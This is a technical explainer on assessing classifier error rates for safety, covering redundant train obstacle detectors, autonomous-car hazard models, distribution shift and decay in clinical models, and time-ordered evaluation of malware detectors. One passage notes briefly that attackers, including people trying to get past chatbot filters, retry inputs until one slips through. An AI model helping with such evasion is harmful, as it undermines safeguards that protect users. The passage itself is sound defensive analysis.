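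Conventional safety standards treat hardware failures as random and software failures as the result of design mistakes, which careful development should remove. A classifier's errors don't clearly fit either category. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) proposes treating them like random hardware failures and counting both toward the same limit on failure probability. For functions that are seldom needed, SIL 1 allows a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. In the paper's example, half of this is allotted to the hardware and half to the classifier.

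The classifier's half has to cover statistical uncertainty as well as errors. Braband and Schäbe illustrate this with a toy classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement. They calculate the dangerous error rate α from the least favourable parameter values within the confidence limits, and add 2γ for the chance that the true values lie outside those limits:

0.05 = α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125

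Half of the classifier's share is therefore reserved for uncertainty in the estimate. At SIL 4, where Braband and Schäbe put the limit at 0.0001, an equal split would leave the classifier with an allowed error rate of 0.000025. They find the calculation complicated even for their toy example. They say developers can avoid such an assessment by using AI only where it has no critical consequences, or by adding a simpler conventional system that checks its dangerous decisions.

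### Six channels for a driverless freight train

Another way to meet a strict target is to combine several imperfect detectors. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) presents such a design for uncrewed freight trains. Each of its three modules has two channels with separate cameras and processors. One channel uses a neural network, and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. Apart from rare hardware faults, the train therefore continues towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

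The calculation has three steps. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles and the two channels of a module fail independently, the module misses 0.04², or 0.16%. If the three modules are also independent, the probability that all of them miss is 0.0016³. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that an obstacle or unusable image data occur twice a day, so the hazard rate is

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

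The paper limits the hazard rate to 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper end of SIL 3, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. The system's hazard rate is almost 300 times lower than this limit, but a single module's would be far above it. The paper gives the single-module rate as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but 2/24 × 0.0016 is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This error doesn't affect the final result.

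The result depends heavily on the assumption that the six channels fail independently. The calculation raises a rather poor miss rate to the sixth power, although all six cameras look at the same track in the same weather. If all six channels missed the same obstacle once in every 830,000 obstacles, those misses alone would use up the tolerable hazard rate.

Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to recognise fog or snow and trigger an emergency stop. To check whether the two channels in a module are independent, they propose identifying which pixels mattered for each channel's output and testing statistically whether the two sets of pixels are related. They infer that the channels' misses are independent if the two sets are unrelated. That inference is weak because two channels could rely on different parts of an image and still both miss a grey boulder on grey ballast. A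 more direct test would count how often both channels miss the same obstacle.

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained neural networks on simple tasks, such as recognising handwritten characters and small photographs, using different data, architectures and starting values. The errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation of about 0.6. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks data from different simulated sensors helped more, but not enough to provide the full benefit of independent errors.

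Applying the beta model from the runway example to the six channels, each with a miss rate of 4%, gives these hazard rates:

| Correlation between channels | Hazard rate per hour | Meets the limit of 10⁻⁷? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | yes |
| 0.01 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ | yes |
| 0.1 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | no |
| 0.6 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | no |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for this train, since Gottschalk and colleagues compared neural networks with each other and half of the train's channels could use conventional methods. But even a correlation of 0.1 is enough to exceed the limit 35-fold, so justifying the design would require good evidence that the correlation is lower.

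The hazard rate also leaves out unnecessary braking. If each of the six channels independently raised a false alarm 1% of the times it checked a clear track, together they would stop the train almost 6% of the time. The result applies only up to 120 km/h, because the researchers found no reliable failure probabilities for faster trains. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), two of the researchers and other colleagues judge driverless high-speed passenger trains in open environments infeasible for this reason.

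Extra layers of protection can also interfere with each other. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) simulated a train that had to recognise stop signals. A "safety shield" accepted signals only at known positions, and a separate checker tried to confirm each detection. Each measure prevented false detections on its own, but using both gave worse results than the shield alone. The checker sometimes rejected correctly detected stop signals, which could let the train run past them.

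### Hazards detected late

Detecting an obstacle five seconds late may be useless, because a freight train at 120 km/h covers 167 metres in that time. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) describes three ways to measure lateness: the distance to the obstacle at detection, the time left before the train reaches it, and the reaction time since it appeared. None works in every situation. Distance isn't applicable when an obstacle appears suddenly, the time left depends strongly on speed, and reaction time requires knowing when the obstacle first appeared, which is hard to establish.

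*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) includes late detection in a model of a self-driving car. When a hazard arises, the car either recognises it at once or overlooks it for a time. An overlooked hazard can cause an accident, disappear, or be detected late, which may still end in an accident. The researchers counted a hazard whenever a vehicle could be within five seconds of a collision, given plausible braking and acceleration. In drone recordings of German motorways, the average interval between hazards was about 18 seconds.

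Because hazards are so frequent, small error probabilities add up. If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, the modeled probability of an accident is almost 2% over 9,100 hours, a little more than a year of non-stop driving. If it overlooks five in 10,000, the probability is about 8%. Multiplication gives a similar answer for the first case. The car meets roughly 1.5 million hazards in that time and overlooks about 150. If one in 10,000 of these late detections leads to an accident, the total probability is about 1.5%.

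The same study found that how long the car overlooks a hazard made no visible difference, even when the researchers made that time ten times longer. This surprising result seems to follow from the design of their model, which gives an overlooked hazard a fixed probability of ending in an accident, whatever the delay. The result is therefore weak evidence about real delays. To test their effect, a model would have to make an accident more likely as the distance to the hazard shrinks.

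*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of the model, which distinguishes fast from slow driving and intersections from the roads between them. In this version, the driving policy, the part of the system that decides how to respond, can also make mistakes after a correct detection. In the experiments on late detection, the car at first overlooked one hazard in 10,000, and the policy's failure rate was twice as high after a late detection as after a timely one. The simulation gives the probability of a serious accident after 9,100 hours. The other rows below are calculated from that probability using the formula for P(T).

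| Hours driven | Policy failure rate 10⁻⁵ | Policy failure rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| 9,100 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 9.5% | 3.3% |

A fleet of 1,000 cars with the less reliable policy should expect about 18 serious accidents in 9,100 hours of driving per car.

Popov and colleagues say that such figures are worse than those for human drivers, who travel hundreds of millions of kilometres between fatalities and several million between injuries. At an average of 60 km/h, 1.8% works out at one serious accident in about 30 million kilometres. That lies between the two human figures, so whether it is worse than human driving depends on how many of the serious accidents would be fatal.

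In these simulations, the driving policy mattered much more than perception. When the researchers varied both, raising the share of overlooked hazards from one in a million to one in 10,000 made almost no difference. But both rates assume very good perception. The researchers describe even one in 1,000 as likely very optimistic, and the 2022 paper cites an empirical estimate of one in 100. With a perfect driving policy, the probability of a serious accident after 9,100 hours was 0.1% if the perception system overlooked one hazard in 1,000, and about a tenth of that if it overlooked one in 10,000.

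### Averages that hide bad conditions

All of these calculations use fixed error rates. Both papers on self-driving cars admit that this is a simplification and say that the mathematics can handle rates that vary with time. The product λq in the exponent then becomes an integral:

P(T) = 1 − exp(−∫ λ(t) q(t) dt), taken from 0 to T

The harder task is to find λ(t) and q(t), and yearly averages can be a poor substitute because trees fall on railway lines in storms, when camera visibility is also poor. Suppose it is stormy for 10% of the hours, and that obstacles are then ten times as common and the system is ten times as likely to miss each one. Multiplying the obstacle rate by the failure probability, each averaged over all hours, gives only a third of the true hazard rate. Developers can avoid this mistake by averaging the failure probability over obstacles instead of hours, which requires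 a test set with as large a share of storm obstacles as the railway will have.

Averaging the per-image miss rate can also understate the risk, because q rises steeply with the miss rate. Suppose the runway detector has a miss rate of 0.1 on 95% of flights and 0.2 on the remaining 5%, perhaps because of heavy rain. Its average miss rate is 0.105, below the limit of 0.124. Yet even with independent images, it would fail on about 2.4 signs in 10,000, which is over the target, and four-fifths of those failures would come from the rainy flights. Pai says that the miss rate may change over the long run and that the calculation holds only while the distribution of inputs stays stable.

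## Why do error rates change after release?

A classifier that nobody updates gives the same answer to the same input, however long it has been in service. If the train's detector missed 10% of obstacles in testing and misses 15% the next winter, something outside the program must have changed. It may be the images the detector receives, what counts as the right answer, or the equipment and people around it.

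### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe what a classifier meets in use by a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of an input x occurring together with a true label y. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

A distribution shift is any change in this joint distribution. The three best-known kinds differ in which factor changes.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. In winter, more of the images are dark, but a tree across the line still counts as an obstacle. The detector in the earlier example missed 2.5% of obstacles by day and 40% at night. A fifth of the test obstacles occurred at night, so the overall miss rate was 10%. If half of next winter's obstacles occur at night, the overall rate will rise to about 21%, even though the day and night miss rates stay the same.

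In a label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. For example, a stormy autumn brings down more trees, but fallen trees look the same as before.

In concept drift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a COVID-19 mortality model trained before vaccination, which would greatly overestimate the risk of death once most patients had been vaccinated. Unless vaccination is an input, the model makes the same prediction for a patient in 2020 and a patient in 2022 with identical results.

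Real changes often combine these kinds, and some fit none of them neatly. *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (Ackerman, Raz and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that learned to recognise mobile phones before smartphones existed. Phones may be as common as ever, but they look different, so p(x | y) has changed. Papers also define the terms differently. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses "data shift" for any change in the joint distribution and "data drift" for a gradual one, while Ackerman and colleagues reserve "drift" for changes that affect performance.

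A measured error rate can also change because people correct the labels. In software security, flawed code is labeled harmless until someone finds the flaw. To account for this, *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) trained vulnerability detectors only on what was known at each date and tested them on the following period. It found no significant trend in precision or recall, although both would be expected to rise as the training data accumulated.

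### When dangerous cases become more or less common

The effect of a label shift follows from simple arithmetic. Write π for the prevalence, and suppose that recall stays at 90% and specificity at 95%, as in the 10,000-case example. Then

accuracy = 0.90π + 0.95(1 − π) = 0.95 − 0.05π

precision = 0.90π / (0.90π + 0.05(1 − π))

| Prevalence | Misses per 10,000 cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision |
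|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 400 | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 475 | 94.75% | 48.6% |
| 0.5% | 5 | about 498 | 95.0% | 8.3% |

The number of missed dangers differs fortyfold between the top and bottom rows, while accuracy differs by one percentage point. If recall and specificity had been equal, accuracy would not have changed. Ackerman and colleagues write that a change in the mix of classes is not drift and would not normally affect accuracy. They are right about accuracy, but such a change can still increase the number of missed dangers, and a railway operator would want to know if missed obstacles rose from 50 to 200.

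A fall in prevalence raises the share of alarms that are false. At a prevalence of 0.5%, there are eleven false alarms for every correct one, and a train driver may well start to ignore them all.

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, use the precision formula to argue against the common practice of resampling the test set until its prevalence matches the one expected in use. They advise developers to measure recall and the share of harmless cases flagged as exactly as possible, and then calculate precision for any prevalence of interest. They also prove that if both measured rates are within their margins, the resulting range for precision is never wider than the larger of the two relative margins. In the running example, these margins are about 3% for recall and 9% for the share of harmless cases flagged, so the range for precision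 is at most about nine percentage points wide at any prevalence. The calculation still assumes that p(x | y) hasn't changed, which is often untrue.

### Sensors, records and software

Error rates can change when sensors age or hospitals replace them. Ackerman and colleagues mention X-ray lamps, whose images change as the lamps age. New equipment can also change a classifier's output. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's classifier for breast X-rays in Britain, on images from 115,973 women screened in 2015 and 2016. It flagged 6.3% of women X-rayed on an older scanner and 10.9% of those on a newer model from the same manufacturer. Most studies would not detect such a difference because, according to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, they test one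 algorithm at one site with one device.

The researchers then ran the classifier at 12 London sites in 2023, using a threshold set on the 2016 data and without letting it influence anyone's care. In the first two weeks or so, it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, the classifier's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so it still ranked them as well as before, but its scores had moved relative to the threshold. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would have missed a change that could have sent hundreds of healthy women for further tests. The 2023 AUC is fairly uncertain because the 9,266 women included only 73 with cancers found at screening.

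Changes in what people record are harder to spot than a new scanner. Subasri and colleagues studied a model that predicts deaths in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They detected no shift when two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which measures heart damage, with a more sensitive version. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, one for heart failure and one for blood clots. After these changes, the model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases, and after the change in heart-failure testing it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The pandemic produced no detectable shift over the whole period, only a temporary one in April 2020. Elsewhere, one widely used sepsis alert system had to be switched off during the pandemic because it did not work properly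 with the changed mix of patients, according to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*.

The software that supplies a classifier's inputs can matter as much as the passage of time. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, separated the two for a model that predicts infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals. Like most such models, it had learned from a research database, into which staff load hospital records after some delay and tidying. In live use it needs the data the same day, so the hospital built a second data pipeline. The researchers ran the model live for a year on 26,864 hospital stays and kept the scores from clinicians, so that nobody could act on them. Afterwards they extracted the same year's data again from the research database. This gave them three AUCs:

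| Period | Source of the data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | research database | 0.778 |
| 2020–21 | research database | 0.783 |
| 2020–21 | live pipeline | 0.767 |

The first two rows differ only in time and the last two only in software, so the total decline splits into two parts:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016

The model's AUC fell by 0.011 in its live year, and the live pipeline accounts for the whole drop. The ranking did not get measurably worse with time, even though the year fell during the pandemic. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the live and database pipelines at least once. Replacing the live pipeline's medication histories with the database's version raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787 in data from the first half of the year. However, the 95% interval for the total decline is wide, from −0.033 to 0.056, because only 188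 patients in the live year became infected. The study is therefore better evidence that a model can run for a year without a large decline than that the live pipeline caused a small one.

The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, worsened from 0.163 to 0.189, and nearly all of that change was associated with the passage of time. Giving every patient the average risk of 0.7% would have scored about 0.007, so the model's outputs were never realistic probabilities, although Ötles and colleagues call its calibration fair. Precision at a fixed threshold also fell, from 3.6% to 2.6%, although infections were about as common as before. As in the London screening services, performance at the fixed threshold worsened more than the model's ability to rank patients by risk.

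### When people respond to the classifier

When people act on a classifier's predictions, they can change the outcomes used to measure its error rates. Suppose the 10,000 cases are hospital patients, and doctors treat all 925 whom the classifier flags. Without treatment, 450 of those would have fallen seriously ill. If the treatment works for half of those 450, the hospital will record 225 flagged patients who fell ill, 700 flagged patients who didn't, and the same 50 unflagged patients who fell ill. Measured recall falls from 90% to 82% and measured precision from 49% to 24%, even though the classifier's decisions are the same. If the treatment always worked, measured recall would fall to zero.

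The bias can also go the other way. If doctors look for the disease mainly in flagged patients and discover only 10 of the 50 misses, measured recall will be 98%. Both effects may be present at once, and the records alone won't show how large either is. This is why Ötles and colleagues and Kelly and colleagues could learn more about their classifiers by keeping the outputs from the people making decisions. But a silent trial can't show how those people would have responded to the outputs.

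People also adapt to a classifier, which can change its inputs or the consequences of its errors. A train driver who trusts the detector may look at the track less, so a miss that the driver would once have caught leads to a collision. If a doctor waits for the alert before ordering a blood test, the model runs without a result it would have used.

Fraudsters, malware writers and users trying to get past a chatbot's filters deliberately look for inputs that the classifier will miss. The miss rate on a test set comes from cases that nobody selected for that purpose. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting through, someone who can make 22 attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can then repeat or share whatever worked, so the classifier misses a growing proportion of positive cases.

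### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model for predicting sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an evaluation of the model covering 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts for 18% of the stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

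This gap is unlikely to be decay over time, because the data begin in the year of release. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes it to definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The two sides had used different definitions of sepsis as the true label, and the model had learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised, which is of little use to them.

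In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran on the same patients without showing clinicians its scores. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

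The new version's alerts were live, so they could have affected the labels and distorted these figures. But sepsis remained about as common as in earlier years at all four sites, which suggests that any such effect was small.

Prevalence alone can't explain the differences between the health systems in the study. AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, but it was 0.92 and 0.90 at the two health systems with the least sepsis, and 0.82 and 0.85 at the two with the most. The patients must have differed in other ways, and so did the locally adjusted models. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital's threshold could therefore become badly wrong if its patients gradually came to resemble those at another hospital.

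### Four systems that nobody changed

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on decline in use. Kopanitsa followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. Kopanitsa tracked the AUC and the calibration slope, which compares the spread of the predicted risks with the spread of the real ones and is ideally 1. At a slope of 0.71, a patient whose predicted odds are ten times another's really has odds only about five times as high.

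| System | AUC: validation, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: patient outcomes, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the AUC hardly changed in the first six months, but the slope fell by 0.13. Ranking worsened more in system D, while system C's AUC fell by only 0.02.

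Kopanitsa found that calibration declined most when more of a model's inputs, such as recent vital signs or pending laboratory results, were missing at the time of prediction. Patients' age and other demographic characteristics had almost no association with the decline. This fits the findings from Toronto, where the frequency of blood tests mattered, and it suggests that hospitals should watch for changes in their data collection at least as closely as for changes in their patients.

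The study is observational, though, and feedback could have produced part of the pattern. Systems A and B prompt staff to act, and they lost the most calibration. If staff successfully treat the patients with the highest scores, those patients will fall ill less often than predicted, and the slope will drop. Kopanitsa found little association between calibration and how often staff acknowledged or overrode system B's alerts, or a similar signal for system A. But these measures don't show whether treatment prevented the outcome.

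### How general is the decline?

People who argue that models inevitably decay often cite a figure of 91%. It comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, who combined 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices with four standard types of model, making 128 pairs. They simulated 20,000 deployments. In each, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it d days later, and compared its mean squared error with the error at the start:

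E(d) = MSE(t₀ + d) / MSE(t₀)

The error grew with the model's age in 91% of the pairs. Sometimes it grew slowly, and sometimes it rose sharply after a year of good performance. In other cases the typical error stayed low while the errors became more variable.

These models predicted quantities such as tomorrow's temperature and were not classifiers, so a larger squared error doesn't translate into any particular miss rate. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide to using AI in pathology, warns against reading the 91% as the share of diagnostic tools that will degrade, and calls degradation a potential risk rather than inevitable.

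Vela and colleagues also conclude that this ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data can't fully explain. That is hard to accept, because the model stays fixed after training. They excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted, but the relation between that quantity and the inputs could still have changed slowly. Neighbouring days also resemble each other, so a model trained up to Sunday will tend to predict Monday better than a day next year, even if the climate or the market never changes. Their finding that ageing depends on the choice of model is more useful. On one dataset, a neural network failed after about a year, while a simple linear model stayed accurate.

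The evidence on classifiers is mixed. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier that predicted which questions on the Stack Exchange forums would attract engagement. Its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 within 52 weeks, worse than guessing, so some of the patterns it had learned must have reversed. Retraining it every quarter kept its performance much more stable. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) reports weekly tests of a classifier that identifies internet-connected household devices by their network traffic. Over 2022 and 2023, its performance declined at first, then partly recovered in the second half of 2023 without any repair, as the behaviour of some devices became more like the training data again.

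A classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, has continued to perform well in India, where it has screened more than 600,000 people. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, had eye specialists grade 4,537 photographs, sampled about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023 across 45 sites. For severe disease, recall was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%, similar to the results of earlier studies. The classifier graded four severe cases as moderate, but the clinics refer moderate cases too, so every severe case in the sample still led to a referral. Precision was only 50.7%, which matches the formula's result for a prevalence of 3.7%. If prevalence fell to 1%, precision would drop to about 21% without any change in the classifier.

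This stability may be partly because the specialists' label depends only on the photograph. Billing practice, treatment and late laboratory results can't change that label, but they can change both the inputs and the labels of a model that uses hospital records. Models that use images can still get worse, however. Kopanitsa's system D also relied on scans, and its AUC fell by 0.07. Brant and colleagues also report one figure for the whole period, and their sample contains only about eight severe cases per quarter, too few to show whether performance declined in the last year.

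## How can a test before release show decay over time?

Developers can use old data to estimate how much the passage of time alone affects an unchanged classifier, which an ordinary test score doesn't measure. In a time-ordered split, they pick a past date, train the classifier only on cases from before it, and then score it separately on cases from each later month.

The method requires dated cases that span a long period. Much of the evidence comes from detectors of malicious Android apps, because researchers have millions of dated apps and attackers change theirs quickly.

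### How a random split leaks the future

Researchers often split their data at random instead of by date. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the cases into ten random parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. The classifier can therefore learn from cases that are more recent than the ones it is tested on.

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Suppose a new family appears in June 2016 and the dataset contains three of its apps. If one is in the test part, the chance that the other two are as well is only about 1%. The classifier has therefore almost always trained on a close relative of the app it has to recognise, while a classifier in use in June 2016 would have had none to learn from. The classifier also learns from 2018 training data which Android functions later apps use, including some that didn't exist in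 2016. The labels may also reflect discoveries made years after the app appeared.

### TESSERACT

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and Jordaney (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this matters. They set three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
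3. The share of malware in the test set must match the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The third rule matters because malware researchers usually report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision depends on prevalence, so F1 does too. A classifier with 90% recall and 95% specificity has an F1 of 0.77 if 10% of the apps are malicious and 0.94 if 90% are. The paper on the malware detector MaMaDroid reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data that were 86% malware.

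The researchers trained three malware detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, using 129,728 apps in all. Under cross-validation with 10% malware, Drebin had an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid had 0.83. With the time-ordered split, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32, and a neural network had the highest score, 0.64. MaMaDroid had the lowest score on this split, although its published score was the highest of the three.

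The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) added two more years of apps, for a total of 259,230. Drebin's F1 was 0.85 under cross-validation and 0.47 with the time-ordered split. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, scored 0.84 and 0.36, although error counts elsewhere in the paper imply about 0.45 for the time-ordered split.

Part of this fall is due to a smaller training set rather than ageing. Cross-validation trained each model on about 233,000 apps from all five years, while the time-ordered split used only the 57,740 from 2014. But Drebin scored 0.75 in the first three months of 2015, so the smaller training set probably explains no more than about 0.1 of the fall.

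Breaking the second rule raised Drebin's score from 0.58 to 0.77 in the original study but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 in the extended one. Mismatched dates can therefore make a score too high or too low.

Other kinds of malware change more slowly. A detector of malicious Windows programs averaged an F1 of 0.80 over 21 months. A detector of malicious PDF files averaged 0.97, but over only ten weeks, which is too short to show much about decay.

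### Area under time

To summarise a series of monthly scores, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed the area under time (AUT). If f(x₁), …, f(x_N) are the scores in N successive periods, then

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

This is the area under the line joining the scores, scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1. The score can be F1, recall or any other metric between 0 and 1. Suppose a railway tests two obstacle detectors on five successive months and measures their recall:

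| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Detector B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

For detector B, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.92, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.92, so its AUT is their mean, 0.86. Detector A has the same AUT, but it is getting steadily worse, while B had one very bad month. The two can also miss different numbers of obstacles, because AUT doesn't account for how many obstacles each month contains. If month 3 was stormy and had 300 obstacles, while the other months had 50 each, A would have missed 70 obstacles and B 112.

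AUT also gives the first and last months half the weight of the others, although the last month is usually the best guide to the next one. Kan and colleagues suggest calculating it over shorter windows as well. Their results for Drebin show why:

| Test year | AUT of F1 for the year | Best quarter | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
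| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

The AUT for all four years is 0.50, which doesn't show how performance changed in the last quarter. For safety, recall is more informative than F1. Drebin's AUT for recall was 0.39, so in an average month it missed about 61% of the malware. Its precision was much higher, at 0.75, so someone who looked only at its alarms would have had little reason to worry.

Researchers still use AUT. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that ranks detectors by their AUT over four rounds of apps from 2020 to 2022. But the ranking can depend on the years chosen. The neural network that did best in the original two-year comparison was no better than Drebin over four years, with an AUT of 0.49 against Drebin's 0.50.

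Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, use "temporal luck" to describe how a detector's score can depend on which years are chosen for the test. They trained five detectors on one year and tested them on the next, for four successive pairs of years. On one dataset, MalScan's AUT was 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. Another detector, Drebin, scored higher in the first three tests and lower in the fourth. The researchers recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over all the start years, which are 0.56 and 0.16 for MalScan and 0.72 and 0.06 for Drebin.

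They also found problems that a time-ordered split doesn't fix. Two datasets that both followed the TESSERACT rules gave consistently different scores for the same years. One possible reason is where the apps came from. When they took harmless apps from one source and malware from another, the best detector had an F1 of 0.94. Its F1 fell to 0.08 when they swapped the sources in the test set, so it had mostly learned to recognise the source.

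The dates can be wrong. Kan and colleagues used the date inside each app's code file, and in a check of 25,000 apps, it matched the date an antivirus service first saw the app. Chow and colleagues point out that attackers can easily change the date in the file, and that old malware circulates for years. They recommend using the date an app was published in a store.

### Rolling evaluation

All these tests leave the classifier unchanged, but many developers plan to update theirs. Rolling evaluation simulates those updates. The developers train the classifier on the first year of data, use it to predict the next month's cases, and record the errors. They then add that month's cases, with their true labels, to the training data, retrain, and repeat the process for the following month. Each new month's cases are used for testing before training, so no prediction uses later data.

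When Kan and colleagues retrained every month in this way, Drebin's four-year AUT rose from 0.50 to 0.79 and DeepDrebin's from 0.49 to 0.82. This required labels for all 201,490 test apps. They cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 apps a day by hand, so labelling them all would take almost seven years. They also tried labelling only the 1% of each month's apps that the detector was least certain about. That took 1,993 labels, or about 25 days of work, and achieved nearly half the improvement.

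A rolling score measures a series of classifiers and the procedure that produces them. It can't show how long any one classifier would stay accurate without updates, so developers who might skip an update need the fixed test as well. The score is also too high if the simulation uses labels sooner than they would be available in practice. Antivirus verdicts can take about a year to stabilize, so a realistic simulation would either retrain on year-old apps or use provisional labels that are sometimes wrong.

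### When the labels change

Late labels are a bigger problem for programs that look for security flaws in source code. If someone discovers in 2015 that a file has a flaw, a dataset compiled in 2020 will label the file as vulnerable even for 2013. A model trained "as of 2013" on that dataset would learn from a discovery made two years later.

*Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog*, by Paramitha, Feng and Massacci, avoids this by training models only on what was known at each date. For each year in four datasets, the researchers tested five models twice. The first test used held-back examples from the same body of knowledge, which resembles what a research paper would report. The second used flaws that became public during the following year, which resembles what a user would experience.

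For three of the five models, recall was significantly higher in the first test. A result picked at random from the first test would have higher recall than one picked from the second 70% to 75% of the time. Precision did not differ significantly.

Only one of the study's 40 trend tests found an improvement over the years, and the researchers conclude that most of the models are not learning. That conclusion is too strong for at least one dataset, the one for the program Poppler, which had test cases for only five years. With five points, even an improvement every year could not have passed their threshold for significance.

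In a further experiment, the researchers added code that people believed harmless at the time but later found to be flawed, and labelled it harmless. Precision dropped because the models flagged much of this code, and the test counted those correct warnings as false alarms. Scoring with the old labels gives the figures a user would have seen at the time. To learn how many real dangers a model misses, developers should train it on the labels known at the training date but score it with the best labels available today, since an undiscovered flaw can still do harm.

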